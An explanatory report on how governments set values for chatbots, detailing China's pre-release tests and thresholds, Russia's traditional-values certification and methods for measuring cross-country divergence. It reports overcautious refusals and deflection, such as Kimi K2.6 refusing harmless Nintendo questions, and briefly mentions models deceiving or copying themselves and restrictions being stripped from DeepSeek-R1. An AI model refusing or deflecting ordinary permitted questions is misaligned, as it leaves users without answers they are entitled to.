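# National value requirements for chatbots and the fragmentation of model behavior

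## How a chatbot gets its values and how a government can set them

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out requests written in ordinary language. Nearly all current chatbots run on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Many people now consult chatbots about politics, history and religion, and some governments have responded by naming the values that the answers should reflect. China tests chatbots against core socialist values before the public may use them. Russia will certify models against traditional values from March 2027. The United States has used government purchasing rules and consumer law against answers that officials regard as ideological.

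A value requirement is a state rule or condition that a chatbot's answers fit values the state has named. If many states adopt one, chatbots in different countries may give different answers to the same question (fragmentation). Their answers may also become more alike (convergence), for instance if companies build one cautious product for every market.

A chatbot's "values" is a loose term that in practice refers to model behavior, meaning what the chatbot says, refuses and emphasizes across many prompts. Companies can shape that behavior through the training data, later training (known as post-training), hidden instructions from an operator, and filters on input and output. The question "Is China an autocracy?" can illustrate what each of these methods can do.

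### Four places where values enter

A chatbot first gets its values from the text its developer gathers to train it, most of it from the web. The model learns whatever patterns the text contains, including political ones. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested this on Llama 2, a Meta model that had been trained on little Chinese text. They further trained copies of it, each on 64,000 Chinese documents of a different kind, and asked about China's political system in Chinese. The original model answered that China is an autocratic country, as did a copy trained on ordinary Chinese web pages. A copy trained on news articles scripted by the state answered that China is a democratic country. Copies trained on other state-controlled news denied that China is autocratic but described its system as a hybrid.

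No one had instructed any of these copies to defend the government. Scripted text also appears in ordinary training data. In CulturaX, a large public collection, 1.64% of the Chinese documents shared long passages with state-coordinated media, and the share was up to 24% among documents that mention certain leaders and institutions. Waight and colleagues could not see how commercial developers mix their data, so the size of the effect in any given product is uncertain. But a government that tightly controls its press can probably influence the answers of foreign chatbots without passing any law about them. Developers can counter this influence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of their data, partly because Russian law suppresses competing views on some topics and leaves mainly the state's view on the web.

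A base model fresh from this process only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually by having people or other models rate sample answers and then rewarding the model for the kind of answer that rates well. If the raters prefer "people's democracy" to "autocracy", or if the training examples pair the question with an apology, the finished chatbot will tend to do the same. Some developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publish long documents describing the behavior they intend. McMullan and Frazier explain in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (2026) that these documents help to determine which examples a model trains on and which answers are rewarded, so an edit to the document affects later models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports signs that Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba,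 acquired its sensitivity on Chinese politics during post-training, but found no such pattern in a pair of Llama 2 models.

The operator of a chatbot can also place a hidden text, the system prompt, before every conversation. Adding a line that tells the model to describe each political system in the terms of that country's own constitution could change the answer about China within minutes and at almost no cost. The results can be erratic. When Elon Musk's company xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, one new instruction called for more "politically incorrect" answers. Ball and Hackemann (2026) recount in *Position* that antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler followed.

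Filters are separate programs that check the user's question before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user, so a model may write a frank answer about autocracy that nobody reads. Financial Times journalists saw a finished answer from Yi-large, a Chinese model, that criticized Xi Jinping disappear and a refusal take its place. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) provides clearer evidence from a test unrelated to politics, in which models answered questions about company annual reports. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 of the questions as high risk when reached through the service of its Chinese maker, Moonshot AI, but answered all 20 when the identical requests went through an outside company's connection. Eight of the refusals concerned Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose report quotes a speech by Xi, and six concerned Nintendo, whose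 report contained nothing politically sensitive.

Ball and Hackemann compare these methods by cost and by how deeply they change the model. Changing the training data takes the most money and skill and alters what the model knows. Post-training is cheaper and its effects persist, though further training can gradually undo them. System prompts and filters are easy to change and don't alter the model. Most products combine several methods. DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and retrain its parameters. It has restrictions from post-training, and its official app adds filters that interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that engineers have since edited the downloaded model so that it answers such questions, with little loss of general ability.

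Where a restriction is located matters most to people outside the country that made the rule. Someone in Brazil who downloads a Chinese model gets its post-training but not the company's filters. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between limits in the provider's service and limits in the model's parameters. Its experiments could not fully separate the two, but Chinese open-weight models, too, refused more often when an otherwise identical political request concerned China.

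### What counts as a value requirement

Many rules affect what chatbots say without being value requirements. A ban on illegal content covers material that the law forbids to everyone, such as images of child abuse, and a chatbot complies by leaving it out. A value requirement also applies to lawful opinions, and if it demands a particular emphasis, leaving material out may not be enough to comply. The distinction is less clear where criminal law protects an official view. In a country where insulting the monarch is a crime, a ban on illegal content can keep a chatbot from discussing the monarchy as thoroughly as any value requirement.

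A rule that chatbots must be accurate holds them to a standard the state doesn't control. It is a matter of record whether China holds competitive national elections, but calling the country an autocracy depends partly on how one defines democracy. An accuracy rule becomes a value requirement when officials decide which answer to a contested question like the second counts as accurate.

India's rules of February 2026 fall outside the definition because they name no values that a chatbot's answers must fit. They require prominent labels on AI-generated material and give social media platforms three hours to remove whatever the authorities flag. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), a survey by the US organization Freedom House, reports fears that the government will use the deadline against journalism and satire, which would be censorship but not a value requirement.

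The European Union's AI Act is harder to classify because it refers to values. Its opening recital, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, describes the whole law as being in accordance with "Union values". The articles ban certain practices, including some kinds of manipulation, and require developers to document their models and disclose information about training. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights and to society, which could in time affect how those models answer. But no authority tests a chatbot's answers against Union values, and no company needs a passing score to sell one. An official benchmark of European values, with market access depending on the result, would turn those values from a reason for the law into a standard for answers.

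### Four levers

A government's strongest way to set a chatbot's values is to control permission to operate, as China does. A company that fails the state's test may not offer its chatbot to the public, so the rule covers every lawful user in the country. The rule also encourages excess caution, because a company may lose its permission over one forbidden answer but risks very little by refusing needlessly. Liu and colleagues expect developers in that position to restrict more than the state requires, and the Nintendo refusals look like a small example.

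A state can instead leave the market open and reserve an official status for models that pass, with benefits such as subsidies or access to public bodies. Russia's certificate is one example. The pressure such a status puts on a company depends on what the company would lose without it.

A government can use purchasing to influence a chatbot's values by having its agencies buy only models that meet stated conditions. This approach suits a country whose constitution restricts the regulation of speech. McMullan and Frazier argue that an American law dictating what a developer's values document must contain would probably violate the First Amendment, but that the government, as a buyer, may decline a model that fails its specifications. The conditions formally apply only to models that agencies buy, but a company that doesn't want to maintain two versions may give everyone the one that meets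 them.

Finally, consumer law lets a state act against products already on sale. Agencies that police misleading claims can argue that a chatbot advertised as neutral deceives buyers if its answers favor one side. This power is broad because it covers companies that have not asked the state for anything, but the agency has to show deception, and a political slant is difficult to prove.

By late 2026 at least four states had adopted binding rules that meet the definition or come close to it. China's have applied since August 2023, Russia's take effect in March 2027, and the American purchasing rules bind federal agencies and their suppliers. Vietnam is the borderline case. Its AI law, in the text published by the government's newspaper, Báo Chính phủ, includes a duty "to comply with ethical standards and cultural values of Viet Nam". The law took effect on 1 March 2026, but most existing systems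 have until March 2027 to comply, and those in health, education and finance have until September 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam artificial intelligence law foundation and outlook* (2026). A more detailed ethics framework, issued within days, applies directly to AI in public administration and public services, and Conventus Law notes that it only encourages everyone else to follow it. It is unclear whether any Vietnamese official will check a public chatbot's answers against cultural values. Other countries may well have similar clauses, since they are easy to overlook in a long general statute. Most recent AI rules are narrower, though. Vesteinsson found that governments were concentrating on child protection, sexual imagery, labeling and impersonation.

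### Measuring fragmentation and convergence

To measure fragmentation, researchers can ask the versions of a chatbot offered in different countries the same list of questions, in the same language and the same week. They should ask each question several times, since answers vary between runs. People who do not know which version produced an answer then record the position it takes, or that it takes none. Fragmentation between two versions is the share of questions on which they take different positions. Convergence is a fall in that share when researchers repeat the questions later.

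Suppose three national versions, A, B and C, receive ten yes-or-no questions. The answers below are invented, and R marks a refusal.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Version B | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Version C | yes | no | no | R | R | R | R | no | yes | no |

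Comparing the versions two at a time gives these shares:

| Pair | Different positions | One version refuses | Same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| A and C | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| B and C | 20% | 40% | 40% |

C refuses to answer four questions in ten. If those questions are dropped, A and C disagree on one in six of the rest, about 17%, which makes A closer to C than to B. That figure leaves out the refusals. Counting every refusal as a disagreement would raise it to 50%, but refusing to answer is not the same as holding the opposite opinion.

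The problem gets worse over time. If a new filter makes C refuse question 2 as well, A and C no longer take different positions on any question. Fragmentation then appears to have ended, although users have only lost another answer. If C instead stops refusing and contradicts A on all four questions, no refusals remain, but the share of different positions rises from 10% to 50%. Refusals therefore need a separate column.

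Liu and colleagues found that when requests came in Chinese, Chinese-developed models shifted from refusing toward deflecting, which means answering something other than what the user asked. Counting only refusals would make this shift look like greater openness.

A difference between two versions also does not show what caused it. Rival chatbots within one country disagree too, so a gap between countries has to be judged against that baseline. Models from different countries differ in training data and design as well as in the rules their makers face, so Liu and colleagues rely on a second kind of comparison, in which they keep the model fixed and change only the country named in the request. The two comparisons measure different things. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports on a July 2026 study by the Oversight Board, which reviews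 Meta's content decisions. In the study, Anthropic's chatbot Claude agreed to write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but declined to write one against Thailand's king or China's leader. Claude treated the rulers unequally, but if it responds in the same way to users in Bangkok and in Boston, there is no fragmentation between those two places.

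## China's core socialist values rules and the tests before release

China's value requirement is the oldest of those now in force and comes with the most detailed tests. Chatbots must uphold the core socialist values, a list of twelve that the Communist Party adopted in 2012. Four are goals for the nation (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), four are goals for society (freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law), and four are virtues for citizens (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship). The Party also decides what the words mean. It uses "democracy", for example, to mean a system under its leadership, without competitive national elections.

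The duty comes from Article 4 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Seven agencies jointly issued the measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The article's first clause tells providers to uphold the values and bans inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, endangering national security, harming the country's image, encouraging separatism or instability, and promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. It also bans fake and harmful information. The other clauses require providers to prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and trade secrets, protect other people's health, reputation and privacy, and improve transparency and accuracy. Article 4 doesn't explain how a chatbot could uphold the values other than by avoiding the banned content. Article 5 encourages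 "positive, healthy, and uplifting" output but doesn't require it.

### Who must comply

The Interim Measures cover any organization or person that offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Companies, universities and research institutes that build or use a model without offering it to the mainland public are exempt. An engineering firm whose staff use an in-house chatbot therefore needs no approval under these rules, nor does a laboratory testing an unreleased model.

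Only services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The Measures do not define the phrase, but a general chatbot open to the public easily fits it. If a chatbot run from abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 directs the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, to have other agencies take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. Penalties for domestic providers come mostly from older statutes. Where those set no penalty, the agencies can issue warnings, criticize a company publicly, order corrections and suspend the service.

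### The 31 risks

Article 4's terms are too general to test a chatbot against. TC260, a government standards committee on cybersecurity, supplied the detail in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then published a national standard that builds on that document, GB/T 45654-2025, as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry helped to draft it.

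The standard names 31 risks in five groups, which follow the five clauses of Article 4.

| Group | Risks | What the group includes |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism and threats to unity or stability; terrorism and extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and pornography; false and harmful information; anything else the law prohibits |
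| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; any other kind |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; revealing trade secrets; unfair or monopolistic competition; other violations |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health; unauthorized use of a likeness; damage to reputation; damage to honor; invasion of privacy; misuse of personal information; other violations |
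| Failures in sensitive services such as medicine and finance | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content; content without gross errors that is still too unreliable to help |

For testing purposes, upholding the twelve values means avoiding eight kinds of content, and the list doesn't mention any of the values by name. Some of these categories are very broad. An accurate account of a famine or a massacre could count as harming the national image, and the standard makes no exception for true statements.

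### From training data to filing

Under the national standard, a developer must sample each source of training data, such as a website, data supplier or open dataset, before collecting from it. The developer may not use the source if more than 5% of the content carries a risk from the first four groups. It samples again after collection, with the same limit, and then filters the remaining data using lists of forbidden keywords, classifiers (models trained to sort content into categories) and human spot checks. Developers who use foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard sets no ratio. The 2024 document also barred any material that China's internet controls block. The 2025 standard omits that sentence, though other laws may still keep such material out.

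Post-training uses examples labeled by people. The developer must train and test these workers, and must write separate rules for labels used to train the model on tasks and labels used to train it on safety. A second person must approve every safety label. For task labels, checking a sample from each batch is enough, but one illegal item in the sample invalidates the whole batch.

Next the developer builds three banks of test questions. It uses the largest to check whether the model's answers contain any of the 31 risks. The second contains questions the model must refuse, and the third contains questions it must not refuse. The developer writes all these questions itself, along with the criteria for judging answers to the largest bank. The standard contains no sample questions or approved answers, so two careful companies could set different limits on what a model may say.

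For the answer test, people mark the model's replies to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the largest bank, and software marks replies to at least 1,000 as well. In each check, at least 90% of the replies must be free of all 31 risks. The refusal test uses at least 300 questions from each of the other two banks. The table gives the thresholds for these steps and for checking the developer's records.

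| Step | Minimum size or sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Screening a source, before and after collection | Random sample | Reject if over 5% is illegal or unhealthy |
| Final data check by people | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% acceptable |
| Final data check by software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Keyword list | 10,000 entries | At least 200 per values risk and 100 per discrimination risk; weekly updates |
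| Answer question bank | 2,000 questions | At least 50 per values or discrimination risk and 20 per other risk; monthly updates |
| Must-refuse bank | 500 questions | At least 20 for each of the 17 values and discrimination risks; monthly updates |
| Must-answer bank | 500 questions | At least 20 per topic; monthly updates |
| Answer test, by people and by software | 1,000 questions each | At least 90% acceptable in each |
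| Must-refuse test | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Must-answer test | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Records of source screening, open datasets and data purchases | 10% of each | All in order |
| Data the developer collected itself | 1,000 items, then a further 100 | Collection records for all 1,000; none of the 100 taken against the owner's stated wishes |
| User input reused for training | 10% or 1,000 items | User's authorization for every item |
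| Data known to hold personal information | 10% or 1,000 items | Consent or another legal basis for every item |
| Search of all training data for personal information | 4,000 items, and 4,000 more for sensitive information | Consent or another legal basis wherever it turns up |
| Labeling records | 10 sets | Different people label and review |
| User's option to keep input out of training | None | For example, no more than four clicks away |

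Only a few of these figures, including the 5% source limit and the 90% pass mark, appear in the standard's main text. Most of the others are in an appendix of reference methods.

The main text also specifies that the 90% applies to the model's original output, before any other processing. On that wording, a company can't pass the test by putting a strict filter in front of an unrestricted model. It has to build much of the restraint into the model's parameters, which other people receive if the company releases the model for download.

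The developer then reports to the regulator. Under the 2024 document, the assessment report needs signatures from the company's legal representative and the people responsible for the safety assessment and for its legal part. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a Bit Wise explainer based on the May 2024 draft of the national standard, lists three other documents that go to the authorities: the labeling rules, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. Developers may hire an outside agency to run the tests, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost none had.

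Officials also get access to the model before release and run their own tests, the content of which is not public. A model must pass the company's own tests, but that doesn't guarantee approval. Provincial offices of the Cyberspace Administration often ask for better results than the standard requires. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of the standard's 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of 97% instead of 95%.

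After release, the provider has to monitor what users type, employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and suspend users who keep entering forbidden material. The 2024 document set the limit at three such entries in a row or five in a day, while the 2025 standard lets each provider choose a number and announce it. Providers must also repeat the safety assessment after an important update to the model. As Bit Wise points out about the draft, it isn't clear which updates count as important.

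### Why too many refusals also fail

A chatbot that refused every question would fail only the must-answer test. It would score 100% on the answer test, because a refusal contains none of the 31 risks, and it would also pass the must-refuse test. Without the must-answer test, a cautious company could satisfy the regulator with a product nobody would want to use, even though the Interim Measures also commit the state to promoting the industry.

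The topics in the must-answer bank suggest a political purpose too, although the standard doesn't state one. The bank has to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The state has its own account of most of these subjects to promote. If a developer put the question "Is China an autocracy?" in both the must-answer bank and the answer bank, a refusal would count against the model in the must-answer test, and the answer "yes" would probably count against it in the other test, as harm to the national image. The official description of China as a people's democracy would pass both. Together, the two tests push a model toward stating the official view, which a ban on certain content could not do alone.

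That pressure is limited because the developer writes the questions and can fill the must-answer bank with easy ones about rivers and festivals. The standard also doesn't define a refusal, so a model that responds to a question about the one-party system with a paragraph on economic growth has arguably not refused. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested deflected more when the request was in Chinese.

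### What the 90% test can detect

Because random samples vary, a model slightly below the pass mark will sometimes pass and one slightly above it will sometimes fail. If 89% of a model's answers are acceptable, it will average 890 acceptable answers per draw of 1,000 questions, with a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.89 × 0.11), or about 9.9. It will reach the pass mark of 900, about one standard deviation above its average, in roughly 17% of draws. A model with a true rate of 91% averages 910 and passes about 88% of the time.

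| True rate of acceptable answers | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | under 1% |
| 89% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 53% | 28% |
| 91% | 88% | 77% |
| 92% | 99% | 98% |

The last column assumes that the human and software checks use separate draws and that people and software would mark the same answer alike. All the figures treat the question bank as very large. If it holds only the minimum of 2,000 questions, each draw uses half of them, so luck matters less. The chance of passing one check is then about 9% for the 89% model and 95% for the 91% model.

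The test's sampling separates a model with a true rate of 88% from one with a rate of 92% almost perfectly, but it separates 89% from 91% less reliably. Repetition weakens the test, because a company that tests itself can draw a new sample of questions and the standard sets no limit on attempts. With a large question bank, five draws would give the 89% model about a 60% chance of passing a single check at least once.

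A bigger weakness is that the score combines all 31 risks. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on subversion, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model could give a forbidden answer to every one and lose only 2.5 percentage points. The must-refuse test has the same weakness. If 20 of its 500 questions concern subversion, a sample of 300 will contain about 12, and the model can fail to refuse 15 questions and still pass. Officials seem very unlikely to approve such a model, so the government's own tests and the keyword filters probably matter more for the most sensitive subjects than the published pass marks.

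### How much of the standard is ordinary safety

By a simple count, three to five of the 31 risks are political. Twenty-three fall outside the core socialist values group and concern discrimination, business conduct, personal rights or reliability. Of the eight within the group, three cover material that many companies elsewhere also restrict: promotion of terrorism, of ethnic hatred, and of violence and pornography. Another three are plainly political, covering subversion, harm to national security or image, and threats to unity or stability. The last two, on false information and other illegal content, may also be political, depending on how officials apply them.

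The standard requires more testing for some risks than for others. If a developer prepared only the minimum number of questions for each risk, 400 of the 1,130 questions, or 35%, would cover the core socialist values group. The group would also account for 1,600 of the 2,500 required keywords, or 64%, because the standard sets no keyword minimum for the commercial, personal or reliability risks. The bank of questions that a model must refuse likewise has to cover only the values and discrimination groups. Bit Wise concluded from similar numbers in the draft that political censorship was the bottom line.

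The national standard also has many provisions with no political content. Developers need consent to train on personal information and must let users keep their conversations out of training. They have to audit their software, look for backdoors in the model, keep backups and let guardians limit children's use. The standard's accuracy test is less neutral than it looks, since content should agree with "mainstream perception" as well as common scientific knowledge.

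In the standard's 2024 forerunner, TC260 told providers to watch for AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and for people using AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 standard has no such passage. Its ordinary safety provisions mostly cover consumer protection, privacy and content moderation.

### The government's reasons and the objections

The Interim Measures aim to promote the healthy development of generative AI, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organizations. They place equal emphasis on development and security and promise "tolerant and cautious" regulation. The national standard says that the technology has brought many new cybersecurity risks and urgently needs a safety baseline. According to its introduction, the standard is aimed mainly at services that can shape public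 opinion.

Critics abroad object to what "safety" covers. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes in its translation of *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a draft companion standard for training data, that the definition includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China. Under the standards, the same screening that removes pornography from a dataset also removes arguments for a change of government, and a developer gets one score for both.

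Chinese companies have objected to the burden of these rules. In an April 2024 article that Bit Wise quotes, Alibaba accepted national security, personal information and trade secrets as red lines, but asked for a more open attitude to other training data and preferred to put more of the controls on output. That would help developers, who already struggle to find enough clean text, but it would also leave more forbidden knowledge in the models.

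Others doubt that the rules work as written. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the requirements on tracing data and respecting intellectual property were hard to enforce. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could train on forbidden data and hide it from the regulator. CSET questions, in the preface to its translation of the 2025 standard, how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. The tests are also simple. They consist of single questions and do not require anyone to try to trick the model, although a separate standard on machine learning security may cover some attacks of that kind.

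These doubts concern the training data more than the answers. An inspector cannot easily reconstruct the data a model was trained on, but anyone can ask the model about Tiananmen. The provincial offices' demand for higher scores suggests that enforcement is strictest for the answers, which are easiest to check.

### Companion chatbots and the planned AI law

In 2026 the government extended the values clause to chatbots that act as friends or partners. The Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued rules for them on 10 April, which took effect on 15 July. The rules apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, factual question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless these services offer such interaction.

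The official reason for the rules is emotional dependency, especially among the young. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not real people. Most of the new duties are consistent with that concern. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other companion service. Providers also may not flatter users into dependence. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and must contact a guardian or emergency contact when someone's life is in danger.

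Alongside these protections, the rules ban companion chatbots from producing content that violates core socialist values, and the list of banned content is longer than in 2023. It now includes illegal religious activity, inciting confrontation between groups, and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. Training data must also conform to core socialist values, whereas the 2023 article on training data calls for truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity and doesn't mention them. Companion chatbots therefore face stricter political rules than ordinary chatbots when they discuss a user's faith or family history, though neither subject has much to do with dependency.

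Providers must file a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment before listing it. Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and up to 200,000 yuan where a violation harms someone's life or health. For a large company, the power to halt a service is a greater threat than these small fines. Latham & Watkins thinks the rules probably don't apply to providers based abroad, because the text, unlike the Interim Measures, doesn't mention such providers.

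Chinese scholars have criticized the drafting more than the purpose. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) argue that the rules define key terms loosely, leave unclear which companies in the supply chain are responsible, and sort vulnerable people too crudely. They want regulators to consider a user's mental condition as well. *价值嵌入与程序防御*, by 辛 (2026) of Fudan University, compares an earlier draft with laws in New York and California. In 辛's account, the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and leave relationships with it to the user, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China builds values into the design.

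China still has no general AI law to tie these rules together. The state planning agency said on 31 July 2026 that it would speed up work on one, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reports on the agency's 3 November briefing, describes the plan as basic and comprehensive legislation. Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) quotes an official at the briefing who pointed to AI safety incidents around the world that year and called for common international rules. Such incidents are a reason to regulate what AI systems do, but they have little bearing on what a chatbot may say about the Party. It is not yet clear whether the law will repeat the core socialist values clause. If it does, it could add its own penalties for breaching a duty that the Interim Measures enforce mostly through older laws.

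## Russia's check for traditional values

Russia's value requirement is narrower than China's, on paper. It applies to models whose developers want one of two official statuses, and a chatbot without a status may stay on the market. The requirement comes from Federal Law 243-FZ, on supporting the development of AI, which Vladimir Putin signed in July 2026. The official legal portal published the law on 26 July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The government had sent the bill to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, only a month earlier, and deputies passed it in all three readings in two days.

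An earlier version of the law would have regulated the whole AI market. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains that the final law concentrates on large foundation models. These are programs that can serve as a basis for other software, can handle many different tasks and have at least one billion parameters. Almost any model behind a general chatbot passes that threshold, since even the smallest version of Llama 2, from 2023, has seven billion parameters.

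### Sovereign and national models

The two statuses are "sovereign" and "national". They share three conditions and differ in how much of the work must be Russian.

| Condition | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A Russian legal entity in which the Russian state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen without foreign citizenship controls more than half the votes | Same |
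| Location | Data centers in Russia, owned by a Russian entity, produce the answers and store the data | Same |
| Values | Confirmed compliance with Russian law and traditional values | Same |
| Development | The Russian developer carries out every stage and can reproduce the whole process, including training | The Russian developer sets and changes the model's essential characteristics |
| Foreign components | Development must be fully Russian | Allowed under an open-source license, including other companies' models |

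The ownership condition excludes foreign companies regardless of how their chatbots answer. OpenAI could not obtain either status even if it made a version of ChatGPT that agreed with the Russian government on everything.

In November 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development proposed a further condition for national models: the developer would have to have sole control over the model's essential characteristics and be free to retrain it, even if retraining changes its functions and properties. A Russian company that rents access to a foreign model would fail this condition, but one that downloads an open-weight model and retrains it in Russia could meet it if the license allows such changes.

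### What a status brings

Developers of both kinds of model get priority for state support. They also get government data for training, except personal data and legally protected secrets, and can request data not yet in the official catalogs. The law lets them train on copyrighted works without permission if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is openly available. In August 2026 SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, also listed preferences in government purchasing and priority deployment in some sectors, starting with education and public services.

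Sovereign or national status could become a condition of doing business in some fields. The law allows the government to decide where organizations may use only sovereign or national models, and to set exceptions. For banking and other financial markets, it needs the central bank's agreement. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) mentions government information systems and other sensitive sectors. In June, the office of Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that important critical infrastructure would come first, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The check is voluntary for companies that sell chatbots to the public, but those that sell to ministries or power stations may soon be unable to avoid it.

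The law's general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, and those on the two statuses take effect on 1 March 2027. According to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), if a sector is restricted to sovereign or national models, other models already in use there on 1 March 2027 are exempt until 1 September 2032, as long as the data stays in Russia. A model without either status that a ministry installs in April 2027 would not be exempt, so agencies have a reason either to buy before March or to wait for the first approved models.

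The law adds no penalties. RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, notes that existing law governs liability. A developer whose model fails the check therefore seems to risk losing benefits and reserved markets, not a fine.

### The values in decree 809

For "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", Law 243-FZ uses the list in presidential decree 809 of November 2022, which set out state policy on preserving those values. The list includes human dignity, human rights and freedoms, patriotism, civic-mindedness, a strong family, the priority of the spiritual over the material, justice and historical memory. Officials told participants in the August discussions that they saw no need for a separate list for AI.

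Some of these values would be uncontroversial in most countries, and some can conflict with one another. For example, a chatbot that helps a conscientious objector understand the law on alternative service supports human rights but arguably undermines patriotism. The decree does not rank its values. It was written before most Russians had used a chatbot, so its drafters had no reason to consider how one should answer individual questions.

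China's standard avoids some of this difficulty by translating its values into kinds of forbidden content. Russia could do the same when checking compliance with Russian law, because statutes already forbid particular statements, but it has no equivalent list of violations for traditional values. In October, Tatyana Matveeva, who heads the presidential directorate for information technology, said officials were still drafting the regulations on values, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. On 4 November, Tatar-inform quoted another presidential official, Alexander Zhuravsky, as saying that the law should require AI to match traditional values, although Putin had signed that requirement three months earlier.

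### The draft rules of November 2026

The ministry announced a package of draft regulations on 27 November and opened it for public comment. On 30 November TV Rain, an independent Russian broadcaster, reported on the part that governs the values check. That part and the draft on granting a status together set out the following procedure.

1. The developer applies to the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The federal budget pays for the examination.
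2. The developer discloses the model's architecture and number of parameters, confirms that its servers are in Russia, and gives the institute unlimited access through an API, a connection that lets the institute's software send the model questions automatically.
3. The institute puts test tasks to the model and compares the answers with reference data. It may use other language models, trained as graders, to do the marking.
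4. With the institute's opinion in hand, the developer applies to the ministry, which checks the documents and asks the security agencies to approve the application.
5. The government commission on digital development makes the final decision, on a recommendation from its AI subcommittee. The ministry then enters the model in a public register.

Officials would update and publish the test tasks at most once a year. Chinese developers write their own test questions, whereas Russian developers would all face the same official tasks. This would make scores comparable, but a developer that has had the tasks for months could train its model on the reference answers.

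News reports on the draft do not give a pass mark or a sample task, so it is hard to judge how strict the examination would be. It is also unclear whether the institute could use the API to see answers before the developer's filters act on them. If the institute could see only filtered answers, a developer could pass by relying on filters, which China's standard rules out.

### From several laboratories to one institute

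Three months earlier, officials and companies had discussed a different arrangement. On 13 August CNews, citing the newspaper Vedomosti, reported that independent laboratories would be able to carry out the check "rather than one designated organization". SecurityLab gives the details, drawing on the same report.

| Step | August discussions | November drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner | Several laboratories with state accreditation | The Institute for System Programming |
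| Before the examination | The developer tests the model itself and submits the results | Reports mention no self-test |
| Disclosure | Architecture, information about the developer, filtering mechanisms | Architecture, number of parameters, server location |
| Tests | Benchmarks prepared by government and business, plus attempts to trick the model | Test tasks with reference data, partly marked by other models |
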